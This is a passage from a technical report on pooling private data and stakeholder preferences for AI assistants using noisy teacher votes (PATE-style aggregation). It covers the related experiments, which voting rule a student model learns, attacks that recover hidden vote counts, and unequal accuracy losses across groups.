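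Each owner trains an expert alongside the same fixed public expert, so the experts work together when the developer combines them. Removing an expert and its list removes all the influence of that owner's data on the model, without any retraining. In PATE, the developer would have to remove the owner's teacher and train a new student.

Shi and colleagues tested FlexOlmo with public web text and seven other datasets that stood in for private ones, such as news, computer code, academic papers and Reddit posts. Across 31 tasks, it scored on average 41% better than the public model in relative terms. Relative gains can look large when the starting score is low; for example, a rise from 10% to 20% on a maths test is a 100% improvement. The largest gains came on tasks related to the private datasets. FlexOlmo also beat earlier ways of merging separately trained models by 10.1% on average.

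FlexOlmo doesn't limit how much an expert can affect the answer. The model combines the chosen experts' outputs using weights that depend on the router's scores. If two experts have scores of 10 and 2 for a token, the first supplies 99.97% of the combined output. Each owner trains the numbers that produce its own expert's scores, and the published formula doesn't cap those scores. An owner could therefore try to attract tokens that have nothing to do with its data, much like the participant who sent an update of −599. Owners can choose to protect their data by training their experts with differential privacy, but this wouldn't limit their influence as a vote does, because an owner who wants more influence can skip it.

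Separate training itself does not seem to have hurt FlexOlmo's performance much. FlexOlmo performed better than a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation, although the standard model might have done better with more computation. Each owner in this experiment had a large dataset on a distinct subject.

Dividing the data reduces accuracy more when the dataset is small and the developer averages the models' predictions. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani measured this in their version of PMixED by removing the privacy protection. The public model predicted the next token correctly 24.4% of the time. Averaging the predictions of eight separately trained models raised this to 30.2%, but 16 models reached only 29.2% and 32 models 27.9%. Going from eight models to 32 lost nearly 40% of the gain from the private data. Each of the 32 models trained on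 only about 65 records.

Averaging also reduces the contribution of specialists. If one of eight owners is a hospital and a user asks about drug doses, FlexOlmo can rely mostly on the hospital's expert. An average gives the hospital's model a weight of only one eighth, and in a vote, seven models with less medical knowledge can outvote it. Limiting every party to one vote therefore loses some of what a party with rare knowledge could add, even without noise.

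## Pooling stakeholders' preferences: the design and the experiments so far

Preferences are harder to pool than knowledge because a party that disagrees with the majority about how an assistant should behave may not be wrong. Researchers have tested several parts of a noisy-vote system for preferences, but there seems to be no published test of the whole design, with or without parties that lie.

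### The design, step by step

The design joins PATE to RLHF. Suppose 1,000 parties share one assistant:

1. The developer collects public prompts, generates pairs of responses, and asks each party which response it prefers in some of the pairs.
2. The developer fits a separate reward model, the teacher, to each party's choices alone.
3. For each new pair of responses, every teacher votes for the one it scores higher. The developer adds noise to the two vote counts and records the winner.
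4. The developer trains one student reward model on the recorded winners.
5. The developer trains the assistant to produce responses that the student scores highly, and releases only the assistant.

Voting on whole responses avoids most of the problems with voting on tokens, because one noisy label covers a response of any length and only two counts need noise.

The second step needs the most data from each party. Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of human judgements about an assistant's answers, has about 161,000 comparisons. Divided among 1,000 parties, that is 161 each, which is very little for training a language model to predict someone's preferences. Much smaller teachers might be enough. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, use a public model to turn each prompt and response into a list of numbers, then compress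 the list to 20 numbers. Their reward models are weighted sums of these 20 numbers, and they report that such models do about as well as a fine-tuned GPT-2. A few hundred comparisons could plausibly be enough to estimate 20 weights. But a party couldn't express a preference about anything the 20 numbers don't capture.

The privacy guarantee depends on how many pairs the teachers label, not how many each party labels. With Gaussian noise of σ = 100 and δ = 0.00001, 1,000 noisy labels have a total ε of about 2.2, as calculated earlier. For 14,000 labels, roughly the size of the smallest dataset in Gao and Yang's experiments, it would be about 9.4, and for 161,000 it would be about 43. The student therefore has to learn from far fewer labels than reward models usually get. With 1,000 parties, this noise would also reverse the result of about 8% of votes split 600–400.

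The last step adds no privacy loss, however long the developer trains the assistant. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, use the same idea with a single reward model. They add noise only while training the reward model, then use that model to choose among the original assistant's responses. This avoids adding noise to the assistant's own parameters, which can make the assistant worse than the model it started from. On Anthropic-HH, with a two-billion-parameter model, their method did better than earlier private methods at every privacy level they tried.

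### Persons, groups and organisations as voters

The developer also has to decide who gets a teacher.

| Voter | Data for its teacher | Number of votes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Often a few dozen labels | Thousands or more | The teacher mostly repeats the public model |
| Group, such as a country or profession | Labels from many members | Dozens or hundreds | One vote hides disagreement inside the group |
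| Organisation | Potentially thousands of labels | Often ten or fewer | The noise drowns out the votes |

If 60% of voters prefer one response and the noise is Laplace with γ = 0.05, the noise would practically never reverse the result among 2,500 people, but it would do so 47.5% of the time among ten organisations.

Individuals are the most natural voters for an assistant that serves the public, and when each voter is one person, a guarantee for each voter protects individual people. But a teacher trained on one person's 50 labels has little to learn from, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that some of those labels may not reflect a settled preference.

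Grouping people solves the data problem but can change the result. Suppose five groups have 100 members each. In three of them, 51 members prefer response A, and in the other two nobody does. Response A wins by three groups to two, although only 153 of the 500 people prefer it. A single member can also reverse the vote of a closely divided group, so the only firm limit on a member's influence is the limit on the group's.

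Organisations can supply more data, and the developer can check that each one exists, which makes it harder for one organisation to register under several names. They also have more to gain from manipulation and more resources to plan it. Because there are so few of them, a plain count would probably work better than a noisy one, as in the earlier example of ten hospitals.

### Disagreement is not error

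PATE was designed for tasks that have one right answer, which teachers sometimes miss. Suppose 101 teachers each independently pick the right one of two answers 60% of the time. Their majority is then right about 98% of the time, so a 60–40 vote is good evidence of the right answer.

Suppose 60% of the parties want an assistant to criticise people's writing bluntly, and 40% want it to be gentle. The vote accurately reflects their preferences, but it isn't evidence that bluntness is correct. Adding parties only makes the estimate of the split more precise. If the same 40% are in the minority on every question, they lose every vote.

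Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, makes a similar point about a different system in which AI models each learn their own users' preferences while observing one another. Preferences have no underlying truth for the models to converge on, so the question is which rule for combining preferences the system ends up following.

In one of Vojnović's examples, a central model gives one response a reward of 6 and the alternative 0, while two other models each give the first response 0 and the alternative 1. If the system adds up rewards, weighted by each model's influence (¼ for the central model and ⅜ for each of the others), the first response wins by 1.5 to 0.75. If it uses only which response each model ranks higher, the alternative wins. A noisy vote also ignores how strongly parties feel. This protects the others from a party that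 exaggerates, but it also means a small group with a lot at stake can't outvote a larger group that barely cares.

Comparisons on which the parties agree also add less to the privacy loss. With 100 parties, γ = 0.05 and Rényi order 9, a unanimous comparison adds about 0.003, while a 60–40 comparison adds the full fixed amount of 0.045, 15 times as much. If half of 1,000 comparisons are unanimous and the other half split 60–40, the contested half accounts for about 94% of the total. A developer with a tight privacy budget therefore has a reason to ask mainly about things on which the parties agree, even though those are the questions for which a shared assistant least needs a vote.

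Abstaining on contested questions avoids this problem. Suppose 100 parties vote on 1,000 comparisons, half of which split 90–10 and half 55–45. The system answers only if the leading count exceeds 70 after adding noise with a standard deviation of 15. About 454 of the 90–10 comparisons would pass, but only about 79 of the 55–45 ones, so contested comparisons would make up about 15% of the student's training data.

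The student relies largely on the public model for the questions it missed, so the company that trained that model could have more influence on those answers than any of the parties.

The developer could instead train the student on the noisy vote counts rather than the winners. As shown earlier, this uses no more of the privacy budget under the fixed charge when each party casts one vote. With 1,000 parties and Gaussian noise of σ = 100, a count of 600 would usually come out between about 400 and 800. Each count is rough, but the errors would largely cancel over many similar comparisons, and the student would learn that about 60% prefer bluntness. The developer would give up the lower privacy loss that data-dependent accounting can show, but that reduction is small when many questions are contested. None of the experiments below tests this version.

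### Which voting rule the student learns

After learning from many noisy labels, the student ranks responses that were not in its training data. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves which voting rule this ranking follows when the labels record the majority's preference without noise.

A reward model gives response *i* a score $r_i$. The standard training method assumes that people prefer *i* to *k* with a probability that rises with $r_i - r_k$ along a fixed S-shaped curve. If the labels cover every pair of responses once, the best-fitting scores satisfy

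$$\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_k)}} \;=\; w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the number of comparisons that response *i* won. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict. It is larger for a response with a higher score, so the scores must rank the responses by their number of majority wins. This is Copeland's rule. It always gives first place to a response that beats every other response head-to-head, if there is one.

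Ordinary RLHF pools the individual labels, so a 60–40 comparison counts as 0.6 of a win for one response and 0.4 for the other. Replacing $w_i$ with these shares gives the Borda count. The two rules coincide when each pair has only one label. Xiao and colleagues think this is the usual practice because a second label would double the cost, and they suggest it as a reason RLHF works well despite the Borda count's known flaws. However, the single label may not match the majority's view.

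Copeland's rule and the Borda count can pick different winners. Suppose 60 parties rank three responses in the order A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A. Response A beats each of the others 60 to 40, so Copeland's rule picks A. The Borda count picks B, which all 100 parties rank above C.

Adding noise to the votes gives a result in between. If the student sees many prompts on which the parties split this way and can't tell them apart, the share of labels that favour A over B equals the chance that A wins a noisy vote. The student then ranks the options by the sum of these chances.

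| Response | Ordinary RLHF (Borda) | Majority labels (Copeland) | Noisy labels, γ = 0.05 | Noisy labels, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 2 | 1.45 | 1.10 |
| B | 1.40 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

The student ranks A first with moderate noise but B first with five times as much, because heavy noise makes the chance of winning depend on the size of the margin. The developer would normally choose γ to protect privacy, but in this example it also determines whether the majority's favourite or the compromise wins.

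Majority labels also don't show how close a vote was. If A beats every other response, no finite scores satisfy the equation, and the gap between A and the rest keeps growing until the developer stops training. The student could end up as confident about a 51–49 preference as about a unanimous one. Xiao and colleagues consider this unfair. They suggest that when three people prefer one response and two prefer another, the assistant should give the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. The strategyproof method described earlier, which draws one teacher at random for each label, would give the student labels in these proportions.

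Sometimes there is no majority favourite. If a third of the parties rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The student gives all three the same score. As the number of responses grows, such cycles become almost certain to appear somewhere, even with only three parties.

Copeland's rule also brings back the incentive to lie. Honesty is best in a single comparison, but the student combines several of them. Suppose three parties rank the responses as follows:

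- Party 1: A, B, C
- Party 2: B, A, C
- Party 3: C, B, A

Without noise, B beats both others and gets the highest score. If Party 1 instead reports A, C, B, then C beats B, and each response has one win. If the assistant then gives each response a third of the time, and Party 1 values A at 1, B at 0.2 and C at 0, Party 1's expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The false ranking is consistent, so the developer can't detect the lie by looking for contradictions. Noise reduces the gain, and with many parties the lie works only if the vote between B and C is close.

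### Experiments that protect a single answer

The experiment closest to a noisy vote on values uses the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 120 societies about subjects such as religion, politics and gender. Qi, Wang and Wang (*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, 2026) trained language models to predict a population's pooled answer to each question. They had a language model reword each of 94 survey questions 20 times, then used 1,500 of the results for training and 380 for testing, keeping all versions of a question in the same set.

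They compared three ways of adding noise. The first, the exponential mechanism, gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon c/2}$, where *c* is the number of respondents who chose it. At ε = 0.1, an answer with 60 more supporters than another is about 20 times as likely to win. This is in effect a noisy vote by the respondents themselves, without teachers. The second, randomised response, takes the median answer and sometimes replaces it with a random one, as in the coin-tossing survey method. The third is DP-SGD.

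| Method (Qwen3.5-9B) | Lowest error | ε at that point |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy, median answer | 0.0917 | none |
| Randomised response | 0.0891 | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.1289 | 32 |
| DP-SGD | 0.1453 | 513 |

The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual answer, as a fraction of the answer scale. By this measure the exponential mechanism was about 41% worse than training without privacy. (Qi and colleagues give 45%, which matches a comparison with randomised response instead.)

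This gap probably comes mainly from the voting rule rather than the noise. As ε grows, the exponential mechanism picks the most common answer, ignoring the order of the scale. If 30% of people answer 1 out of 10 and the rest are spread between 6 and 8, the most common answer is 1, but the median is 6 or higher. Qi and colleagues found that training on the most common answer did substantially worse than training on the mean or median, even without noise. For questions of degree, a developer should therefore pool the answers with something closer to a median than to a vote.

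At ε = 16, randomised response hardly ever changes a label, so its excellent result is less impressive than it looks. Even at ε = 9, with four possible answers, it would change fewer than one of the 1,500 labels on average. Each ε also covers only one answer, so at ε = 16 a respondent who answered all 75 questions behind the training set would have a total ε of 1,200.

Qi and colleagues also tested the methods on Global OpinionQA, a set of questions with the distribution of answers in each country. They measured how closely the model's distribution matched the human one, with 1 as a perfect match. The untrained model scored 0.686 and the model trained without privacy scored 0.843. Randomised response scored 0.748 at ε = 1 and 0.836 at ε = 5, while the exponential mechanism scored 0.729 at ε = 1.

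Models with weak privacy settings became overconfident. They gave their most likely answer an average probability of 0.75, compared with a target of 0.58, while models with strong settings stayed below 0.51. Here the noise preserved some variety that the weak settings lost, but it also made the predictions less accurate overall.

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also protects single labels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. The paper treats the prompts and responses as public, so only the choice between responses is secret. Reversing a choice changes the model's update along a single direction, which anyone can calculate from the public text. The method therefore randomises the size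 and sign of the update along that direction instead of adding noise to every parameter, and the updates remain correct on average.

The researchers tested how often the trained model favoured the response that people had preferred in Anthropic-HH. A model that had learned nothing would be right about half the time.

| Model | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 66.2% | 64.9% | 61.1% |
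| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.8% | 63.6% | 59.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 62.5% | 59.8% | 56.9% |

DP-SGD reached only 55% on Qwen2.5-3B, even at ε = 16. These are good results for hiding a single choice, but ε adds up across a person's choices. At ε = 1, someone who labels 50 pairs has a total ε of 50, so the method does little to limit that person's influence.

### Experiments that protect a record or a person

Gao and Yang protect a whole record, which consists of a prompt, two responses and the choice between them. Their method, DPPrefSyn, creates artificial preference data in four steps:

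1. Sort the private comparisons into five clusters with similar preferences, using noisy methods.
2. Train one small reward model per cluster with DP-SGD.
3. For each public prompt, generate five responses with a capable language model.
4. Pick a cluster at random, in proportion to its size, and use its reward model to choose the best and worst responses.

Each cluster determines a share of the artificial data instead of voting on all of it. A cluster with 20% of the comparisons determines about 20% of the data, whereas in a vote weighted by size it could lose every time. This resembles drawing a ballot at random and should preserve minority preferences better than a majority label would. But the clusters are made up of comparisons rather than people, so one person's choices can end up in several of them.

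Gao and Yang fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the artificial data and used GPT-4o to judge whether the model's answers were better than the responses people had preferred in Anthropic-HH. At ε = 2, the model won 56.48% of the time, compared with 37.02% for a model fine-tuned on the real data with DP-SGD.

Most of this difference has little to do with privacy. Fine-tuning on the real data without noise reached 38.72%. The artificial data contains responses from a more capable model, and imitating the chosen ones reached 55.21%. Training on the preferences between responses added about 1.3 points, which is not much more than the variation between runs. In another test, which trained Qwen-3-4B, the method reached 86.52% when one model wrote the responses and 51.69% when another did. Plain DP-SGD on the real data reached 54.92%. Gao and Yang report that their method still does better when both approaches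 use the same prompts or the same response generator, so the private reward models probably contribute something. But the headline comparison greatly overstates how well the method learns people's preferences.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, protect all of one person's labels, which comes closest to a party-level guarantee. They treat the prompts and responses as public and train one shared reward model. They show why randomising each label works badly here. To give a person with 50 labels a total ε of 8, each label can have an ε of only 0.16, so it stays correct with a probability of 54%. That probability falls towards 50% as each person contributes more labels.

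Their own method averages each user's effect on the reward model before adding noise. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of users and calculate each one's average update.
2. Check, with some noise, whether at least 80% of the pairs of users have updates close to each other. If they don't, stop training.
3. Drop the users whose updates are far from most of the others.
4. Average the remaining updates and add noise.

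The noise can be small because the remaining updates are similar. In one experiment with 1,800 users and 50 labels each, the researchers trained Gemma-2-2B to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared its summaries with those from the same model before preference training. At ε = 3 the trained model won 39% of the comparisons, so training had made it worse. At ε = 8 it won 63%.

The method treats disagreement as error even more directly than PATE does. Suppose users fall into two camps whose updates are far apart. If the camps make up 90% and 10% of the batch, 82% of the pairs are close, so training continues, but the method drops everyone in the smaller camp. If they make up 70% and 30%, only 58% of the pairs are close, so training will normally stop. Dropping outliers makes sense under Zhang and colleagues' assumption that all users share one underlying set of preferences, but with real stakeholders,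 the people dropped would often be minorities.

The reported ε values cover different units, so we can't compare them until we convert them to the same one. The table converts them for a person who contributes 50 labels.

| System | What the reported ε covers | Reported ε | ε for all 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | One choice between two responses | 1 | 50 |
| Qi and colleagues, randomised response | One pooled survey answer | 16 | 800 |
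| Gao and Yang | One prompt, two responses and the choice | 2 | 100, with a much larger δ |
| Zhang and colleagues | All of one person's labels | 8 | 8 |
| Noisy vote with one teacher per person | Everything the person contributes | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The last row is a calculation for 1,000 noisy labels with σ = 100, and no experiment shows how good the resulting assistant would be.

### Separate models without noise

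Two other systems model people or communities separately without adding noise. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) built a classifier for toxic online comments that predicts how each annotator would label a comment. The developer chooses the make-up of a jury, for example by including more members of groups that online abuse often targets, and the system predicts the jury's verdict. When practitioners chose their own juries, the verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 14% of comments. The system predicts all the annotators' labels with one shared network, so each person's data can influence other people's predicted votes.

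*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate small language model for each community and pairs these with a large general one. The large model can summarise all the communities' views in one response, follow the community the user asks for, or combine the communities' predicted answers in proportion to their share of the population. When it summarises, no fixed rule limits how much weight it gives each community. A developer can add a community without retraining the other communities' models.

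Both systems let the developer keep disagreement visible, which may suit many contested questions better than choosing a single winner, especially if different users can have different assistants. A noisy vote is more useful when the parties must share one behaviour, such as a rule about when the assistant refuses a request.

### The missing test

No published experiment appears to combine separate reward models, a noisy vote, a student reward model and an assistant trained with that student model. No experiment seems to have tested such a system with parties trying to manipulate it for their own benefit, either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of learned methods for collective decisions, lists strategic manipulation and the pooling of conflicting preferences among the field's open problems.

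A basic test would not be expensive. A developer could train 1,000 small teachers, have a few parties relabel their own comparisons to favour a particular kind of response, and measure how far the finished assistant moves towards it. For 1,000 labels with σ = 100, the limit proved earlier caps a single party's gain at 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the actual gain is probably much smaller. The test should also include coalitions of 10 or 50 parties, for which the proved limits are weak, and minorities that report honestly, to measure how often the assistant does what they want.

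## Tests of what noisy votes leak and whom they fail

A noisy vote hides what any single party contributed, but it can still reveal how the parties' votes split overall. Its mistakes can also affect some groups more than others. Researchers have tested for both problems, mostly on tasks with right answers.

### Recovering the hidden votes

The system draws new noise for every answer, so asking the same question many times gives varying answers, and how often each one appears depends on the vote counts. Wang, Schuster and colleagues (2022) point out in *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* that an observer can work out the counts from these frequencies, which would be impossible without the noise. Wang's 2024 master's thesis of the same title describes the attack in detail.

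Suppose 100 parties split 60 to 40 and the system adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40 to each count. "Yes" then wins about 64% of the time. An observer who knows the noise level and gets "yes" 64 times out of 100 can calculate that the margin is about 20 votes. With more than two possible answers, the attack works as follows:

1. Ask the same question many times and record how often each answer comes back.
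2. Search for the vote counts that would produce these frequencies. Answer *k* wins with probability

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi_k(a)\prod_{j\neq k}\Phi_j(a)\,da,$$

where $\phi_k(a)$ is the probability density of answer *k*'s noisy total at *a*, and $\Phi_j(a)$ is the chance that answer *j*'s noisy total is below *a*.

3. Add the same number to every count until they sum to the number of teachers. This step is necessary because the frequencies depend only on the differences between the counts.

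Wang tested the attack on the votes of the original 250 teachers for 15 handwritten digits and 15 house numbers. The teachers agreed unanimously on some images, but on one, 117 read a 2 and 99 read a 3. With σ = 40 and the privacy budgets from the original experiments (ε = 1.97 and 4.96), the attack assigned about 11% of the votes (roughly 28 of 250) to the wrong answer for the handwritten digits and 5% (roughly 13) for the house numbers.

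More noise can make the attack more accurate. The table shows a calculation for a 225–25 vote on a question the observer asks 10,000 times.

| Noise (σ) | Times the losing answer appears | Typical error in the estimated margin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 2 | 10 votes |
| 100 | about 790 | 3 votes |
| 400 | about 3,600 | 7 votes |

With little noise, the losing answer almost never appears, so the observer learns only that it is far behind. With very heavy noise, both answers appear almost equally often whatever the votes were. Wang found the same pattern in one of the house-number votes, where the error was largest with almost no noise, fell as the noise increased, and rose again at σ = 400.

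### Why differential privacy allows this

Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn about one party, and the total for 100 parties reveals little about any one of them. In the 60–40 example, a budget of ε = 1.97 allows about 124 questions at σ = 40 under the fixed charge (δ = 0.00001). The observer could then estimate the margin with a typical error of about 6.5 votes. That is precise enough to see that a large minority dissented, but not to tell whether one party switched sides, which would change the margin by only two.

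If the observer could ask 10,000 times, the typical error would fall to about 0.7 votes, and a single switch would usually be noticeable. But the fixed privacy loss counted for 10,000 answers gives ε = 23, which makes the guarantee almost meaningless. In one passage of the thesis, Wang claims that recovering the counts destroys any differential privacy guarantee. This is too strong for an observer who stays within a small privacy budget, and Wang says elsewhere that the attack doesn't violate the guarantee.

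The attack reveals more about groups than about single parties, because the privacy guarantee weakens as the group gets larger. Suppose eight of 100 parties belong to the same religious community, and an observer recovers a 92–8 vote on a question about its practices. The observer can make a good guess about who dissented without detecting any single party's vote.

The counts can also reveal something about the person a question concerns, and the guarantee doesn't cover that person unless their data trained a teacher. Wang removed the education columns from census records, then trained 250 teachers to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. PhD holders made up about 1% of the records, so each teacher trained on only one or two of them, and the teachers disagreed about them more often. Wang then guessed that a person had a PhD whenever the winning answer got less than 75% of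 the votes.

In a test set where half the people had PhDs, 75% of those this rule picked out had one. In the original data, where only one person in 100 has a PhD, the figure would be about 3%. The rule is therefore a poor way to identify individuals, though Wang notes that someone could still use it to discriminate against a group. A smaller test on 20 people, which recovered the votes through repeated queries, gave similar results.

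### Limits on questions

A privacy budget does not reliably stop the attack if the developer uses data-dependent accounting, which charges very little when the teachers agree on an answer. An observer can ask such a question thousands of times with little measured privacy loss. In Wang's tests with 10,000 questions, the measured ε ranged from about 1 to 12, and attacks with a lower ε were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The fixed charge would limit repeated questions better, but honest users would also get fewer answers.

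Wang argues that a cap on the number of questions would make the system much less useful, because training a student takes a similar number of labels. This is true of the printed-symbol student that learned from 10,762 labels, but the handwritten-digit student in the same study needed only about 283. A developer with an easy task could therefore set a much lower cap.

The system could also store its first answer to each question and repeat it, so that asking again would reveal nothing new. But an observer could make small changes to the question that don't affect the teachers' votes. If the system grouped similar questions and limited each group, the observer could look for questions that seem different but the teachers treat alike. In CaPC, where the parties answer encrypted questions, the system can't compare questions. Wang discusses these defences but does not test them.

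Releasing only a student avoids the problem of repeated questions, since the developer chooses the questions and can ask each one once. The student may still learn how the parties' votes split if it is trained on noisy labels for many similar questions. For a 60–40 split at σ = 40, about 64% of those labels would be "yes", and the student's stated confidence might end up near that figure. Anyone who used the student could then estimate the split.

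### Which groups lose most from the noise

Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021), in *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, and Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*, study whether the noise in PATE harms some groups more than others. They compare two students that learn from the same teachers, one from exact votes and the other from noisy votes. The excess risk of a group *a* is

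$$R(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[L_a(\text{noisy votes})\big] - L_a(\text{exact votes}),$$

where $L_a$ is the student's error rate on that group and the average is over the random noise. If a student is wrong about 10% of a group when it learns from exact votes and 16% when it learns from noisy ones, the group's excess risk is six percentage points. The unfairness of the system is the largest difference in excess risk between any two groups.

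Small vote margins are one cause of unequal losses. Suppose 100 teachers usually split 90 to 10 on people from one group and 60 to 40 on people from another. Noise with σ = 40 would overturn 8% of the votes about the first group and 36% of the votes about the second. Margins tend to be small for people near the decision boundary, where a small change in a person's record would change the model's answer. The researchers measure closeness to the boundary as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities that a model gives each answer. With two possible answers, this is 0.5 if the model is undecided and 0.18 if it is 90% confident. In their experiments, the noise overturned votes more often for people closer to the boundary.

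Unusual records are another cause. The researchers rescale every column of the data, so the length ‖*x*‖ of a record (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) shows how far the person is from average. For logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, they prove that the expected distance between the two students' parameters is at most

$$\frac{1}{m\lambda}\sum_{x} p_x\,\lVert x\rVert.$$

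Here *m* is the number of questions, $p_x$ is the chance that the noise overturns the vote on record *x*, and λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the student's parameters small. A wrong label can therefore do more damage if it belongs to an unusual person, so two groups of the same size can lose different amounts of accuracy. A larger λ narrows the gap between groups but eventually makes the student less accurate for everyone.

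This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that unequal losses will occur. Tran and Fioretto checked for them on five datasets:

| Data | What the student predicts | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Whether a person's income is high | White, non-white |
| Bank | Whether a customer will take out a term deposit | Under 60, over 60 |
| Parkinson's | Whether a patient's symptom score is above the median | Women, men |
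| Credit card | Whether a customer will default | Women, men |
| Photographs of faces | The person's gender | Nine age ranges |

The teachers learned from three quarters of each dataset, and the student learned from only 200 of the remaining records. The researchers averaged the results over 100 runs and found unequal losses between groups. They plot the gaps as curves but don't state their size, so it is hard to judge how much the gaps would matter in practice.

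In these experiments, the gap shrank as the number of teachers grew, because the noise overturns fewer votes when the margins are wider. But some inequality may be unavoidable. Tran and Fioretto cite a 2019 proof by Cummings and colleagues that if a classifier satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0 and correctly identifies positive cases at the same rate in every group, it can't be more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer.

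### Soft labels

Tran and Fioretto's remedy is to train the student on the noisy vote counts instead of the winning answers. They divide each count by the number of teachers to get a "soft label", so a 51–49 vote becomes 0.51 and 0.49, plus noise. The student then weights the two answers accordingly.

This might make losses more equal partly because the amount of noise in a soft label doesn't depend on the vote. With 100 teachers and σ = 40, that noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. An ordinary label, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", has a standard deviation of about 0.27 for a 90–10 vote and 0.48 for a 60–40 vote. Soft labels are therefore noisier than ordinary ones when the teachers agree and less noisy when they are divided, so groups with narrow margins no longer get the noisiest labels.

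In the experiments, soft labels narrowed the gap in excess risk between groups, and the students' accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The method doesn't need to know which group anyone belongs to, which helps where the law restricts the collection of such data.

Tran and Fioretto also warn that abstention could be unfair because it can leave some groups out of the student's training data.

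### Noisy votes compared with noisy training

*DP-SGD vs PATE* (Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues, 2021) compared PATE with noisy training (DP-SGD) on handwritten digits and house numbers after making the digit 8 rare. On the handwritten digits, with 500 training images of 8s and 5,000 of every other digit, PATE was about twice as accurate as DP-SGD on the 8s at the same ε. On the house numbers, with half of the 8s kept, both methods classified fewer than 5% of the 8s correctly.

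DP-SGD does more harm to rare groups than PATE does, possibly because it adds noise at every training step, which can drown out what little the model learns from them. PATE's teachers train without noise, and their different mistakes partly cancel out in the vote. Even so, PATE was clearly worse on the rare digit than on the others.

As in the 2016 comparison, PATE may have benefited from its student's access to public images. *Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (2023) compared the individualized form of PATE with a version of DP-SGD that had already trained on the same public images. The two were about equally accurate on handwritten digits, but DP-SGD was 8 to 13 percentage points more accurate on house numbers. The test measured overall accuracy, so it doesn't show which method would treat a rare digit better.

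Uniyal and colleagues found that the number of teachers had the opposite effect to what Tran and Fioretto found, and got the best results with 10 teachers. With 250 teachers for the handwritten digits, or 100 for the house numbers, accuracy on the 8s fell to almost zero. Each of the 250 teachers had seen only about two 8s.

These findings are compatible because excess risk measures only the harm from noise, while accuracy also reflects the harm from dividing the data. The invented figures below show how much the two measures can differ.

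| | Common digits | Rare digit |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all the data | 95% | 80% |
| Student trained on exact votes | 90% | 5% |
| Student trained on noisy votes | 88% | 5% |
| Excess risk | 2 points | 0 points |
| Total loss | 7 points | 75 points |

Here almost no teacher recognises the rare digit, and the teachers agree on the wrong answer, so the noise rarely changes the result. Excess risk is higher for the common digits, even though the student is nearly useless on the rare one. Accuracy and excess risk can also disagree in the other direction. Tran and Fioretto give an example in which two groups have accuracies of 90% and 80% without privacy and 70% each with it. The groups end up equal, but the first has lost twice as much accuracy.

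Ganev (2021), in another paper titled *DP-SGD vs PATE*, provides evidence that the vote itself can erase a rare group. A generator produced artificial digits, and the teachers voted on whether each image was real. Overall, PATE again affected the digits less unequally than DP-SGD, but it tended to make common digits even more common. When only 10% of the 8s remained in the training data, the PATE version produced no 8s, while the DP-SGD version still produced some. PATE failed this way even without noise, and changing the number of teachers didn't help.

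*Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies and found that privacy methods reduced accuracy more for some demographic groups than for others, though most of the studies didn't check for this. The review mainly covers noisy training, so it provides little evidence about noisy votes.

### Groups that want different things

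In all these fairness tests, a group is harmed when the student model gives a wrong answer about its members. When groups disagree about how an assistant should behave, some can be harmed even if the student reproduces the vote perfectly.

In the earlier disagreement about blunt and gentle feedback, 60 parties are on one side and 40 on the other. The majority always wins with exact votes, but only 64% of the time with noise of σ = 40. If we count an outcome that a group doesn't want as an error, the noise gives the majority an excess risk of 36 points and the minority one of minus 36 points. By this measure, the noise would seem unfair to the majority, although the minority would lose every time without it. For preferences, a more useful measure would be how often each group gets what it wants, compared with a standard agreed in advance, such as its share of the parties.

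The way the data is divided also matters. Uniyal and colleagues' 50 teachers each had about ten images of the rare digit, if the division was even. If each teacher represents one party, a minority's examples may be concentrated in a few teachers. If all the images of 8s came from five of the 50 parties, those parties' teachers could learn to recognise an 8, but the other 45, trained without any, would outvote them. PATE's advantage over DP-SGD on the rare digit might therefore disappear in a system with one teacher per party.

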